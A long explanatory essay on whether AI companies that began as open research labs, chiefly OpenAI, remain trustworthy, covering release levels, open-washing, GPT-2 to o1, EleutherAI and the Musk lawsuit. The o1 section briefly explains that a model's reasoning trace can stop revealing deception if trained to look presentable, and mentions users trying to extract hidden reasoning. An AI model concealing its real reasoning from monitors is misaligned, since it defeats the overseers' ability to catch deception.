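# Trust in AI companies that began as open-research organisations, and whether open-source contributions restore it

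## What "open" can mean, and what trust in a company consists of

Several leading AI research organisations began by giving away much of what they made. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, started in 2015 with a promise of open research in its name. Meta, which owns Facebook, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published papers, code and working models for years. All three have since withheld some of their strongest systems and later released part of what they had withheld. Some observers see the later releases as a return to principle, and others see them as advertising.

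The dispute matters beyond the companies' reputations. Regulators and universities need access to a powerful model to find out what it can do. When the maker holds the only copy, it decides who can examine the model, for how long and which parts, and everyone else has to take a good deal on trust.

### What a company can release

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train the model by running enormous amounts of text or images through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. A company can therefore publish or withhold several things separately, chiefly the finished weights, the code that runs the model, the code that trained it and the training data.

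Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options for releasing AI systems on a six-step scale, from systems that only their developers can access to systems whose components anyone can examine. Five levels are enough for comparing companies.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Published paper | A description and the maker's own test results | Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) |
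| Paid access | Answers from a model on the maker's computers | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) |
| Open weights | The trained model, to run and adapt themselves | Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) |
| Open weights with code | The trained model and programs for training it | BERT (Google, 2018) |
| Fully open | All of the above and the training data | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) |

Gopher and GPT-3 were closed models, which outsiders could use only through their makers or not at all. Paid access usually runs through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the company's. The company can monitor these requests for misuse and cut off offenders. It can also switch the model off. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) points out that many research teams built studies on OpenAI's "davinci" text models, which OpenAI later retired,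 putting the reproducibility of a large body of published work in doubt.

When a company releases a model's weights, anyone with the file can run the model, probe it and retrain it for a new purpose. Users can also remove its safety controls, and the company can neither take the model back nor see what people do with it. Because these risks are real, outsiders can't easily tell why a company withholds parts of a model. Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property and misuse as reasons for withholding components, and a company worried about all three looks much like one worried only about competition. Even when the weights are released, few people own the hardware needed to run the largest models.

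A model's weights let outsiders study what it does, but not most of how it came to do it. With the training code, they can also study the method. With the training data, they can trace a bias to its origin or, when a company advertises a high test score, check whether the model was trained on the test questions. That check is rarely possible at present. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

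*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes how much a developer publishes, which it calls "completeness", from the licence terms, which it calls "openness". More than a thousand volunteer researchers built the language model BLOOM in the open and documented nearly everything, but its licence forbids certain uses, so White and colleagues class it as "source-available" rather than open. They count GPT-J, a model from the research collective EleutherAI, as open because its licence has no such restrictions.

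### The Open Source Initiative's definition

For ordinary software, "open" has had a settled meaning for decades. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit founded in 1998, maintains the definition, which requires the author to publish the source code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. This definition fits AI badly because no programmer wrote a model's behaviour line by line, which makes it unclear what its "source" would be.

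After consultations that began in 2022, the Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The four freedoms stay the same. To grant them, under the text of the Open Source Initiative, a developer must provide three things:

- the parameters, on terms that the Initiative approves;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data;
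- "data information", meaning a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third item caused most of the argument. A developer must say where to obtain any data that is public or for sale, but may withhold data that it cannot lawfully share. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* give medicine as the main reason, since a rule demanding every record would exclude any model that a hospital trained on its patients' records. Critics reply that the weights are a statistical digest of the data, so the data is the source and the definition lets developers withhold it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes that disagreement as unresolved. The rule is also easy to misreport. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight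 AI?* (Young, 2026) presents the training data itself as a key element, which is stricter than the definition's text.

Even the looser rule excludes most of the famous "open" models. In 2024 volunteers tried to check 13 systems whose makers described them as open, and according to the Open Source Initiative most reviewers could not find the documents they needed. Five models passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. Three more, including BLOOM, would probably have passed with a different licence. Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. The Initiative presents these results as lessons from the drafting process, not as certifications. They cover a small number of models that are now old.

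A model can fail to qualify as open for either of two reasons, or both. Some developers withhold the training code or any serious account of the data. Publishing these could help competitors and expose the company to lawsuits. Others publish on restrictive terms. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* points out that Llama 3 fails even the older definition of open-source software, because Meta's licence limits who may use the model and for what. Meta rejected the new AI definition as soon as it appeared, as SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024) reported.

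Users, like developers, have moved toward less open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The share of downloads going to models whose makers disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. By then, models with open weights alone had overtaken open-source models in downloads for the first time.

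### Open-washing

Open-washing is presenting a product as open while withholding what people would need to inspect or reproduce it. In a study of open-washing, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse graded 40 text generators and 6 image generators on 14 features, from training data to licence, and found that many systems sold as open source were "open weight" at best. They also described a typical method, which they call release by blogpost. The company announces an "open" model on its website with a table of impressive test scores but never submits a paper for peer review. News outlets then repeat the claim that the model is open.

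Calling a model "open" earns a company praise and may also reduce its legal duties. The draft of the European Union's AI Act that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse examined excused providers of openly licensed models from some of the heaviest documentation duties. If a company released the least understandable part of its system under a permissive licence, it could be exempted from explaining the rest. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that those harmed include small groups that do the full work of openness, because they find it harder to raise money when large firms get the same credit for doing less.

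Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, note that experts do not agree on what openness means in AI, which makes real cases of open-washing harder to identify. Partial release also differs from mislabelling. A company that publishes weights and calls them "open weights" has described its product accurately, however little else it shares.

A company that releases open models is not necessarily transparent. Among developers of open models in the Transparency Index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. Of the six companies scored in every edition, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but in 2025 Meta came last and OpenAI second-to-last. The researchers rewrote many of the questions between those editions, so the rankings are more reliable evidence than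 the change in points.

### Trust and its three parts

Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They argued that people decide whether to trust by judging three qualities, which in plain words are competence, goodwill and integrity. For example, a hospital that sends patient notes to an AI company for summarising needs the company to be able to keep the notes secure (competence), to care about patients and not only its fee (goodwill), and to stick to principles the hospital accepts, including the promises in the company's own privacy terms (integrity).

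Suppose a laboratory promises to publish its models, then keeps the next one secret, and that model turns out to be the best in the world. The model's quality is strong evidence that the laboratory is competent, but it is irrelevant to whether the laboratory keeps its word. The secrecy suggests that the laboratory does not. If anything, the model's quality makes the broken promise worse, because the people who were counting on access are missing something more valuable.

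Integrity may also be the hardest of the three to rebuild. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues (2004) argued that people weigh evidence about competence and integrity differently. People treat a single excellent performance as strong evidence of competence, because an incompetent person could not have managed it. A single honest act is weak evidence of integrity, since dishonest people also behave well when it suits them, but one dishonest act can be enough to convince people that someone lacks it. This work concerned individuals, and it may not apply to companies with thousands of staff and changing leaders. If it does, a series of generous releases will repair less trust than one might expect.

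The company may answer that it broke a small promise to keep a larger one, for instance when it withholds a model that criminals could misuse. That defence can be sincere. People who think it reckless to publish such a model will see the decision as a sign of goodwill, even if disappointed researchers see it as a betrayal. The defence is more believable if the company gave this reason before secrecy became profitable, and if it still publishes models that pose little danger.

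The trust gap is the difference between what a company's name or promises lead people to expect and what they believe it does. It can be wide among researchers who took the promises seriously and close to zero among customers who never knew of them.

### Reputation and adoption

Reputation is how a group rates a company overall, usually measured by surveys. Adoption is how much people use a product. Either can rise while trust stays low, as happened with the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Engineers around the world praised the work, and by Longpre and colleagues' count, R1 was the most downloaded Hugging Face model dating from the year to August 2025. Yet in February 2025 Australia barred DeepSeek's products from government devices on security grounds. Open weights can raise adoption by making trust less necessary, because a developer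 who runs R1 on a private machine sends nothing to DeepSeek and so needs to trust the company much less than someone typing into its app.

Adoption is the easiest of the three to count, but automatic downloads inflate the numbers. One popular tool for running language models downloads a small, old Meta model every time its developers test it, though hardly anyone uses that model. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted one download per user per day, and for their main trends ignored any download more than a year after a model's creation. *The ATOM Report* (2026) combines downloads with the number of new models built from each one and with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Longpre and colleagues had considered OpenRouter but judged its users too narrow a group. None of these figures shows why people chose a model, and download counts leave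 out closed models.

A costly signal is an action that observers can learn from because an insincere actor would lose too much by taking it. A company therefore shows little about its intentions by giving away a tool it never meant to sell, compared with giving away a model its customers were paying for.

The same questions apply to OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, and the software companies Elastic and Redis, which closed and reopened their code. What did the company promise, and to whom? What did it withhold? What did it later give back, and on what terms? Before and after, did anyone measure trust, reputation, or only use?

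## OpenAI from 2015 to 2024: how an open laboratory closed its models

### The founding promise

OpenAI began on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Greg Brockman, a former chief technology officer of the payments firm Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a prominent machine-learning researcher, signed the launch announcement. Donors committed $1 billion.

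The announcement by OpenAI (2015) promised less than its reputation suggests. OpenAI said it would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. It did not promise to release trained models, and the text does not contain the words "open source".

Readers took it to mean more. Higginbotham (2015), covering the launch for Fortune that day, reported that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available. People in the field had good reason to assume the same. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on interviews with members of the AI research community and describes sharing code and models as routine and expected among them. The name "OpenAI" presumably suggested that the laboratory would share at least as much.

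### What the founders meant by "open"

The founders' private emails show what they intended. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, calling it a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). The emails became public through the lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

In June 2015 Altman suggested to Musk an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In November Altman planned bylaws under which nobody could release technology that might endanger humanity without the board's consent. In January 2016 an unnamed correspondent told Musk that he had seen the founders praising open-source AI in interviews and thought the approach dangerous. Sutskever replied to the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name, he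 wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) used this exchange to argue that its name had always stood for shared benefits. The main text of its post quotes Sutskever's message but stops just before the remark about recruitment.

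Several early documents support the company. In March 2016 a fact checker from Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, so he was evidently willing to tell a journalist this. Two copies of the launch announcement also differ. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted it on the day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. In that copy, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". OpenAI's own page now reads "as possible", without the word "safely", which would help the company's case.

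In emails about hiring, however, Brockman said he wanted the launch message to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire", and Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. One founding researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, while OpenAI initially offered its founding team $175,000 each. OpenAI's reputation for working openly and on behalf of everyone helped it recruit despite the lower pay.

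The defence is right that the founders never planned to publish everything for ever, but it is a poor account of what they led other people to expect. They knew that openness attracted researchers and expected to reduce it, yet they let people believe OpenAI would stay more open than they planned. A researcher who turned down a higher salary partly because of that openness could fairly count this against OpenAI's integrity, even if every later decision to withhold a model was wise.

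### The Charter's warning

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI first told the public plainly that it would publish less. It published most of its research at the time, but wrote that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards.

The Charter is the best evidence that OpenAI gave fair notice it would publish less. But the Charter gave only one kind of reason, and did not mention competitors or money. By OpenAI's own later account, the founders had already realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing, and by the end of that year they had agreed to create a for-profit company.

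### GPT-2: a model too dangerous to release, for nine months

OpenAI faced the first test of its openness on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a program that continued any passage of text. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word by training on 8 million web pages, and it could write a page of coherent English, which was new. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would not release the full model, the training code or the dataset. The company published a technical paper and a version with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion weights.

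OpenAI gave misuse as its reason, listing fake news, impersonation, spam and abusive posts. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway, and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It aimed to limit the number of people who could reproduce the model at first, and to give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

Much of the research community objected. The digital-rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists, who then wrote headlines about a robot apocalypse, while refusing it to academics who could have checked the danger. OpenAI published only a bullet-point list on the risks. EFF also rejected the company's comparison with "responsible disclosure", in which security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the vendor fixes it. It argued that nobody could fix society's vulnerability to fake text,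 so no delay would make publication safe.

In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. He argued that society can protect itself from a weapon like a nuclear bomb only by tightly restricting both the materials and the knowledge, because knowing about it does not help anyone survive it. Faked photographs, by contrast, lose most of their power once everyone knows that Photoshop exists. Zhang put GPT-2 in the same category as Photoshop and saw publicity as the remedy. He accepted that a short delay might be sensible, provided that OpenAI committed to a release date.

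The Gradient also published the opposite case, by another contributor. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that the comparison with Photoshop was too reassuring, because media had never been so easy to fake and people had never relied so heavily on social media. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an essay from the teaching group fast.ai, gave the arguments for release but left open whether OpenAI should have released the model.

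OpenAI then gathered evidence and released the rest of GPT-2 in stages, which its critics had not expected. A version with 355 million weights followed in May, and one with 774 million in August. OpenAI reported that by then it had spoken to more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Days after the August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, published their own full-size copy.

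OpenAI released the complete GPT-2 model in November. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda, and OpenAI considered its own detector, which caught about 95% of the model's text, too unreliable to use alone. But the company had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". Because it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat, this is weak evidence that GPT-2 was harmless. The release is better evidence that OpenAI meant what it had said, because the company named a danger, looked for it, and released the model after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

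In 2025 OpenAI portrayed its caution over GPT-2 as the product of an outdated way of thinking about AI. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research who had signed the original announcement, accused the company of rewriting its history (Fortune, 2025).

### Investors arrive, and GPT-3 goes on sale

Less than four weeks after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit, which kept control of the company. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed billions of dollars for computing. It said its daily work would not change, since it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe artificial general intelligence (AGI),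 meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

Fifteen months later it launched a commercial product. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and customers could reach it only through an API. This time the company did not plan a staged release of the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave its reasons in a list of questions and answers:

- selling access would help to pay for its research, safety and policy work;
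- the models were so large that few organisations other than big companies could run them;
- an API would let OpenAI cut off anyone who misused the model, which it could not do after publishing the weights.

The point about size was true of the largest model. Storing 175 billion weights at two bytes each takes about 350 gigabytes, so a user in 2020 would have needed at least eleven of the 32-gigabyte graphics processors that laboratories commonly used. The point about control was also sound. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before launch.

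Reporters noticed the contrast with the year before. Wired's *OpenAI’s Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020) recalled the model that had been "too dangerous to release" and said customers could now pay OpenAI to put its successor to work. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), made much the same point. In September, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019, for use in Microsoft's own products. OpenAI (2020) stressed that other customers would keep their access. Musk, who had left the board in 2018, wrote on Twitter that the deal seemed like "the opposite of open".

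Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office for MIT Technology Review and found "a misalignment" between the laboratory's public statements and its private conduct. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) quoted her finding that February. This is one reporter's judgement, but it does show that doubts about OpenAI's integrity had begun before it sold GPT-3 or any other product.

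OpenAI remained fairly open about how it had built GPT-3. Its research paper gave the model's size, design and main sources of training text, though it identified two large collections of books only as "Books1" and "Books2". A well-funded team could use the paper to try to build the same model, and a group of volunteers tried to do so.

### EleutherAI builds a substitute

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate in Munich when he tried to reproduce GPT-2 in 2019. He planned to publish his copy but decided against it after talking to people at OpenAI. In July 2020 he joined Leo Gao, Sid Black and others in a Discord group to reproduce GPT-3. They called themselves EleutherAI, after a Greek word for freedom.

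OpenAI had not released its training text, so the group's volunteers first assembled the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text from 22 sources, and published it at the end of 2020. They then trained models on computers lent by Google and later by CoreWeave, a cloud company. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion weights, came out in March 2021; GPT-J, with 6 billion, in June; and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, in February 2022. GPT-J performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size. Anyone could download the models, study them and build products on them without asking OpenAI.

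EleutherAI never matched the full GPT-3. Its largest model was about a ninth of the size and arrived nearly two years later, so researchers who wanted to examine the best model of the day still had to use OpenAI's interface. But the volunteers released a capable model together with its data and training code, which OpenAI did not offer even to paying customers. In 2023 they also released Pythia, a family of models with snapshots taken throughout training, so that others could study how a model's abilities develop.

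Misuse of the substitutes also supported part of OpenAI's case. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, retrained GPT-J on posts from a notoriously abusive message board and used it to post thousands of messages there before he stopped it. OpenAI could have closed his account if he had done this through its API, but EleutherAI couldn't cut him off because anyone could download GPT-J and run it themselves.

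Openness about data also exposed developers to complaints. The Pile included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, and because EleutherAI had documented its sources, authors could find out and complain. A Danish anti-piracy group had the collection taken down from its main host in 2023. OpenAI was harder to challenge because it had never said what was in its own book collections.

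### GPT-4: the description disappears

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT had made the company famous. As expected, it kept the weights private, but this time it also withheld the explanation of how the model worked. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's design, including its size, as well as the hardware, the amount of computing, the construction of the dataset and the training method. It gives "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons.

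Withholding GPT-4's method was a bigger change than withholding GPT-3's weights in 2020. OpenAI had told other scientists how to make a model like GPT-3, but after GPT-4 outsiders could only use the product and see its test scores. Sutskever had anticipated this in 2016, when he wrote that OpenAI need not share the science.

Sutskever explained the decision to James Vincent, a reporter at The Verge. As Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, recorded, he ranked the two reasons himself: safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. When Vincent asked why the company had altered its approach, he replied: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." Open-sourcing an extremely powerful AI made no sense, he thought, and within a few years this would be obvious to everyone. (Less than two years later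 Altman said that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" on openness, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported.)

Sutskever's statement "We were wrong" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's defence a year later, that the founders had only ever meant "Open" to refer to sharing the benefits. If that were so, he would have had no mistake to admit, yet he was admitting that the company had changed its view on publishing.

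The critics objected for different reasons. Ben Schmidt, of the data-mapping company Nomic AI, told Vincent that users cannot judge where a model will fail unless they know what went into it, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that its makers might never have tested in snow. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, accepted that a business had every right to keep secrets, but thought OpenAI's secrecy set a bad precedent and left ethical researchers unable to suggest fixes. Jess Whittlestone, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but objected to individual companies making such decisions without independent scrutiny.

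Others minded the name more than the secrecy. Walid Magdy, a fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, said he did not mind OpenAI "sharing nothing" if it renamed itself ClosedAI. Many people made the same joke that week, and *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) collected examples. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI published the weights of its image generator, offered to match the salary of any OpenAI employee who wanted to work on open models. Mostaque and Musk had reasons to embarrass a rival. Magdy had no such obvious interest, and his complaint shows the trust gap most clearly, because a company with a different name could have published the same report without provoking it.

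Vincent also asked Sutskever whether OpenAI withheld its data for fear of copyright claims. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that the company kept it private for the same reason it kept the number of weights private. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material.

### o1: hiding the working

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models. Such a model writes out its working before it answers, and may try several approaches and correct its own errors. Earlier models had done some of this when a user asked for step-by-step answers. OpenAI had now trained a model to do it at length, which greatly improved results on mathematics and programming problems. OpenAI showed users only the answer and a summary of the working, but charged developers who used the API for the hidden text at the same rate as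 for visible output.

In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI gave three reasons for not showing users the model's raw chain of thought: user experience, competitive advantage, and the wish to monitor the model. If developers train a model to keep its chain of thought presentable, the text may no longer reveal what the model is doing, and they lose a way of catching deception. They should therefore leave it uncensored, but it may then contain things that a company would not want to show its customers.

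The argument is coherent, and other safety researchers have made versions of it. But it justifies hiding the text only from ordinary customers, not from outside researchers who study deception. Competition more easily explains why researchers were denied access too. A rival could collect thousands of worked solutions and train its own model to imitate them, which would be much cheaper than discovering the method.

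Simon Willison, an independent software developer who writes widely read notes on language models, called the policy a step backwards for people who build on these systems, because they need to see why a prompt produced its result. Some users tried to get the model to reveal the hidden text, and OpenAI emailed them to warn that they could lose access.

### Misuse, competition and cost

OpenAI explained its closures by the danger of misuse, by competition and by the cost of computing. It introduced them at different times.

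| Reason given | Charter, 2018 | GPT-2, 2019 | GPT-3, 2020 | GPT-4, 2023 | o1, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse or safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competition | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cost of computing | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Misuse is the oldest of OpenAI's reasons for closing its models. Sutskever raised the danger of open-sourcing powerful AI in 2016, before the founders had concluded that they needed investors, so the company did not invent the reason to suit its finances. The risk of misuse explains well why OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2. It also explains why OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, which lets the company cut off users who misuse the model. In February 2024, for example, it closed accounts that it linked to hackers working for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

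Safety is a much weaker explanation for GPT-4, judging by what OpenAI's own chief scientist said. Weeks after ranking safety behind competition, Sutskever said in a talk, excerpted in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), that it would be irresponsible to open-source the powerful models of the future. OpenAI had already closed its models by then, even though he said in the same talk that the capability of current models was not that high.

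OpenAI continued to release some models, including CLIP, which matches images to captions, in 2021 and the speech recogniser Whisper in 2022. These releases do not show whether it closed its other models to prevent misuse or to protect revenue. CLIP and Whisper posed little danger and earned little money, so a company with either motive would have released them.

OpenAI also withheld models that were safe to release but worth money to it, and these reveal more about why it closed its models. The smallest of GPT-3's eight sizes had 125 million weights, about as many as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had published when it announced GPT-2 in 2019. Neither the danger of misuse nor the difficulty of running a huge model was a reason to withhold it, but OpenAI never released it. The case for releasing the largest GPT-3 was less clear in 2020, but by 2023 anyone could download comparable or better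 models, so releasing it would have helped spammers very little. OpenAI retired the original GPT-3 models in January 2024 and still kept the weights, although published studies depended on those models.

Competition explains these choices better, and also explains the early openness. In 2015 OpenAI was competing with Google and Facebook for researchers, who wanted to publish, so openness helped it recruit. By 2023 it was competing for customers, and publishing its methods would have helped its rivals. This explanation is compatible with sincere concern about safety, since people can hold a principle that is also profitable. But outsiders could not tell how much of the secrecy would have remained if it had stopped being profitable.

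Of the three, the cost of computing is the best established. OpenAI says it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, a small fraction of the $1 billion announced in 2015. Microsoft's investment alone had passed $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. No charity was likely to provide that much, and investors wanted OpenAI to have something it could sell in return for their money.

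But cost can justify only some of what OpenAI withheld. A company that makes its money by selling access to a model has a reason to keep the weights private. It could still describe the training data in general terms, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 while selling access to it.

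## The name in court: Musk v. OpenAI and the trademark case

Two lawsuits tested whether OpenAI's name and founding statements commit it to anything. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused the company of abandoning the purpose he had funded. Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur who had bought the web address open.ai before OpenAI existed, fought the company over who could use the name. Both cases went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in federal court in Oakland, where OpenAI won both without having to show that it was open.

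### What Musk asked for

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He alleged a "founding agreement" under which the company would stay a non-profit, build AGI for everyone's benefit and publish its technology unless safety required otherwise. His main example of a breach was GPT-4, whose design OpenAI had kept secret. He asked the court to order the company to publish its research and technology again.

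Nobody had signed such an agreement. Musk based his claim that one existed on emails and the certificate of incorporation that created the non-profit in December 2015. In the certificate, the founders wrote that the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This was the closest OpenAI came to a legal duty of openness, and it went further than the launch announcement. But the words "seek to" and "when applicable" still let OpenAI decide almost entirely for itself what to publish.

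OpenAI answered Musk's complaint about openness with emails in which Sutskever told the other founders to expect less sharing over time and Musk agreed. This is a strong answer to Musk, who had seen the plan. The emails would be less persuasive against someone who had relied only on the public statements, but no such person was suing.

In August 2024 Musk dropped the state case and filed a new one in federal court, where his complaint about openness narrowed. In May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty. Only two claims reached the jury a year later: breach of charitable trust (accepting a gift for a particular charitable purpose and using it for something else) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else).

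Musk's demands had also changed. He now wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's own charity. Even if he had won all of this, OpenAI would not have had to release GPT-4's weights or describe how it made the model.

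### Three weeks of evidence, one question answered

The trial began in late April 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told jurors that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". William Savitt, for OpenAI, replied that Musk "didn't get his way at OpenAI" and sued only after founding a competitor, xAI, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reported. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk's donations came without conditions and that the company had to restructure to keep up with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). Musk had donated $38 million by most accounts, or about $44 million according to The Next Web.

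Brockman's private journal was the most awkward exhibit for OpenAI. In late 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit company, he wrote that if they professed commitment to the non-profit and changed course three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI said Musk's side had taken the entries out of context. The journal is evidence about integrity, but it concerns who would own OpenAI and has little bearing on whether OpenAI would publish its work.

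Musk's testimony gave some support to OpenAI's reasons for secrecy. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning partly to protect a competitive advantage, and Musk admitted under oath to the kind of copying it feared. Savitt asked him whether xAI, a competitor, had trained its Grok models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. Musk called it a general practice among AI companies and, when pressed, answered "Partly".

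On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to reject the case. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, whether Musk had sued in time (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The limit was three years, and they found that Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day and dismissed both claims as "untimely" (Fortune, 2026).

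The court did not decide whether OpenAI had misused a charity. It also left open whether Microsoft had helped and whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should have barred him from suing, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The judge had let a donor's claims go to trial, so the case did not fail on standing, the legal right to bring a claim. Musk said the only question was "WHEN they did it" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

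The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* makes the same distinction, calling the verdict a statement about timing and not about purpose. That is correct, but the deadline for suing is also an obstacle to enforcing a promise of openness. OpenAI became less open in steps, and announced most of them. Musk complained in September 2020 that its deal with Microsoft was "the opposite of open", almost four years before the federal suit. A donor in his position has to sue early, when the breach is small and the company can still plausibly say that it will publish the next model. OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4, the sharpest break, began only in March 2023. A claim based on that alone would arguably have been in time, but Musk no longer had such a claim by the trial.

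### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI had changed its legal form by the time jurors heard the case. In May 2025 it gave up a plan for a for-profit company that its non-profit would no longer control. In October it formed OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest.

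OpenAI needed the consent, or at least the silence, of two state attorneys general, who protect the assets and purposes of charities. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters, had both been investigating. They let the change go ahead on conditions, of which the main ones were:

- the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them;
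- in decisions about safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns;
- the Foundation's safety committee can require changes to a model or stop its release;
- OpenAI must give Delaware notice before it makes significant changes to its governance.

OpenAI could keep every future model secret without breaching any of these conditions. The only one that concerns release lets the safety committee prevent a release but not compel one.

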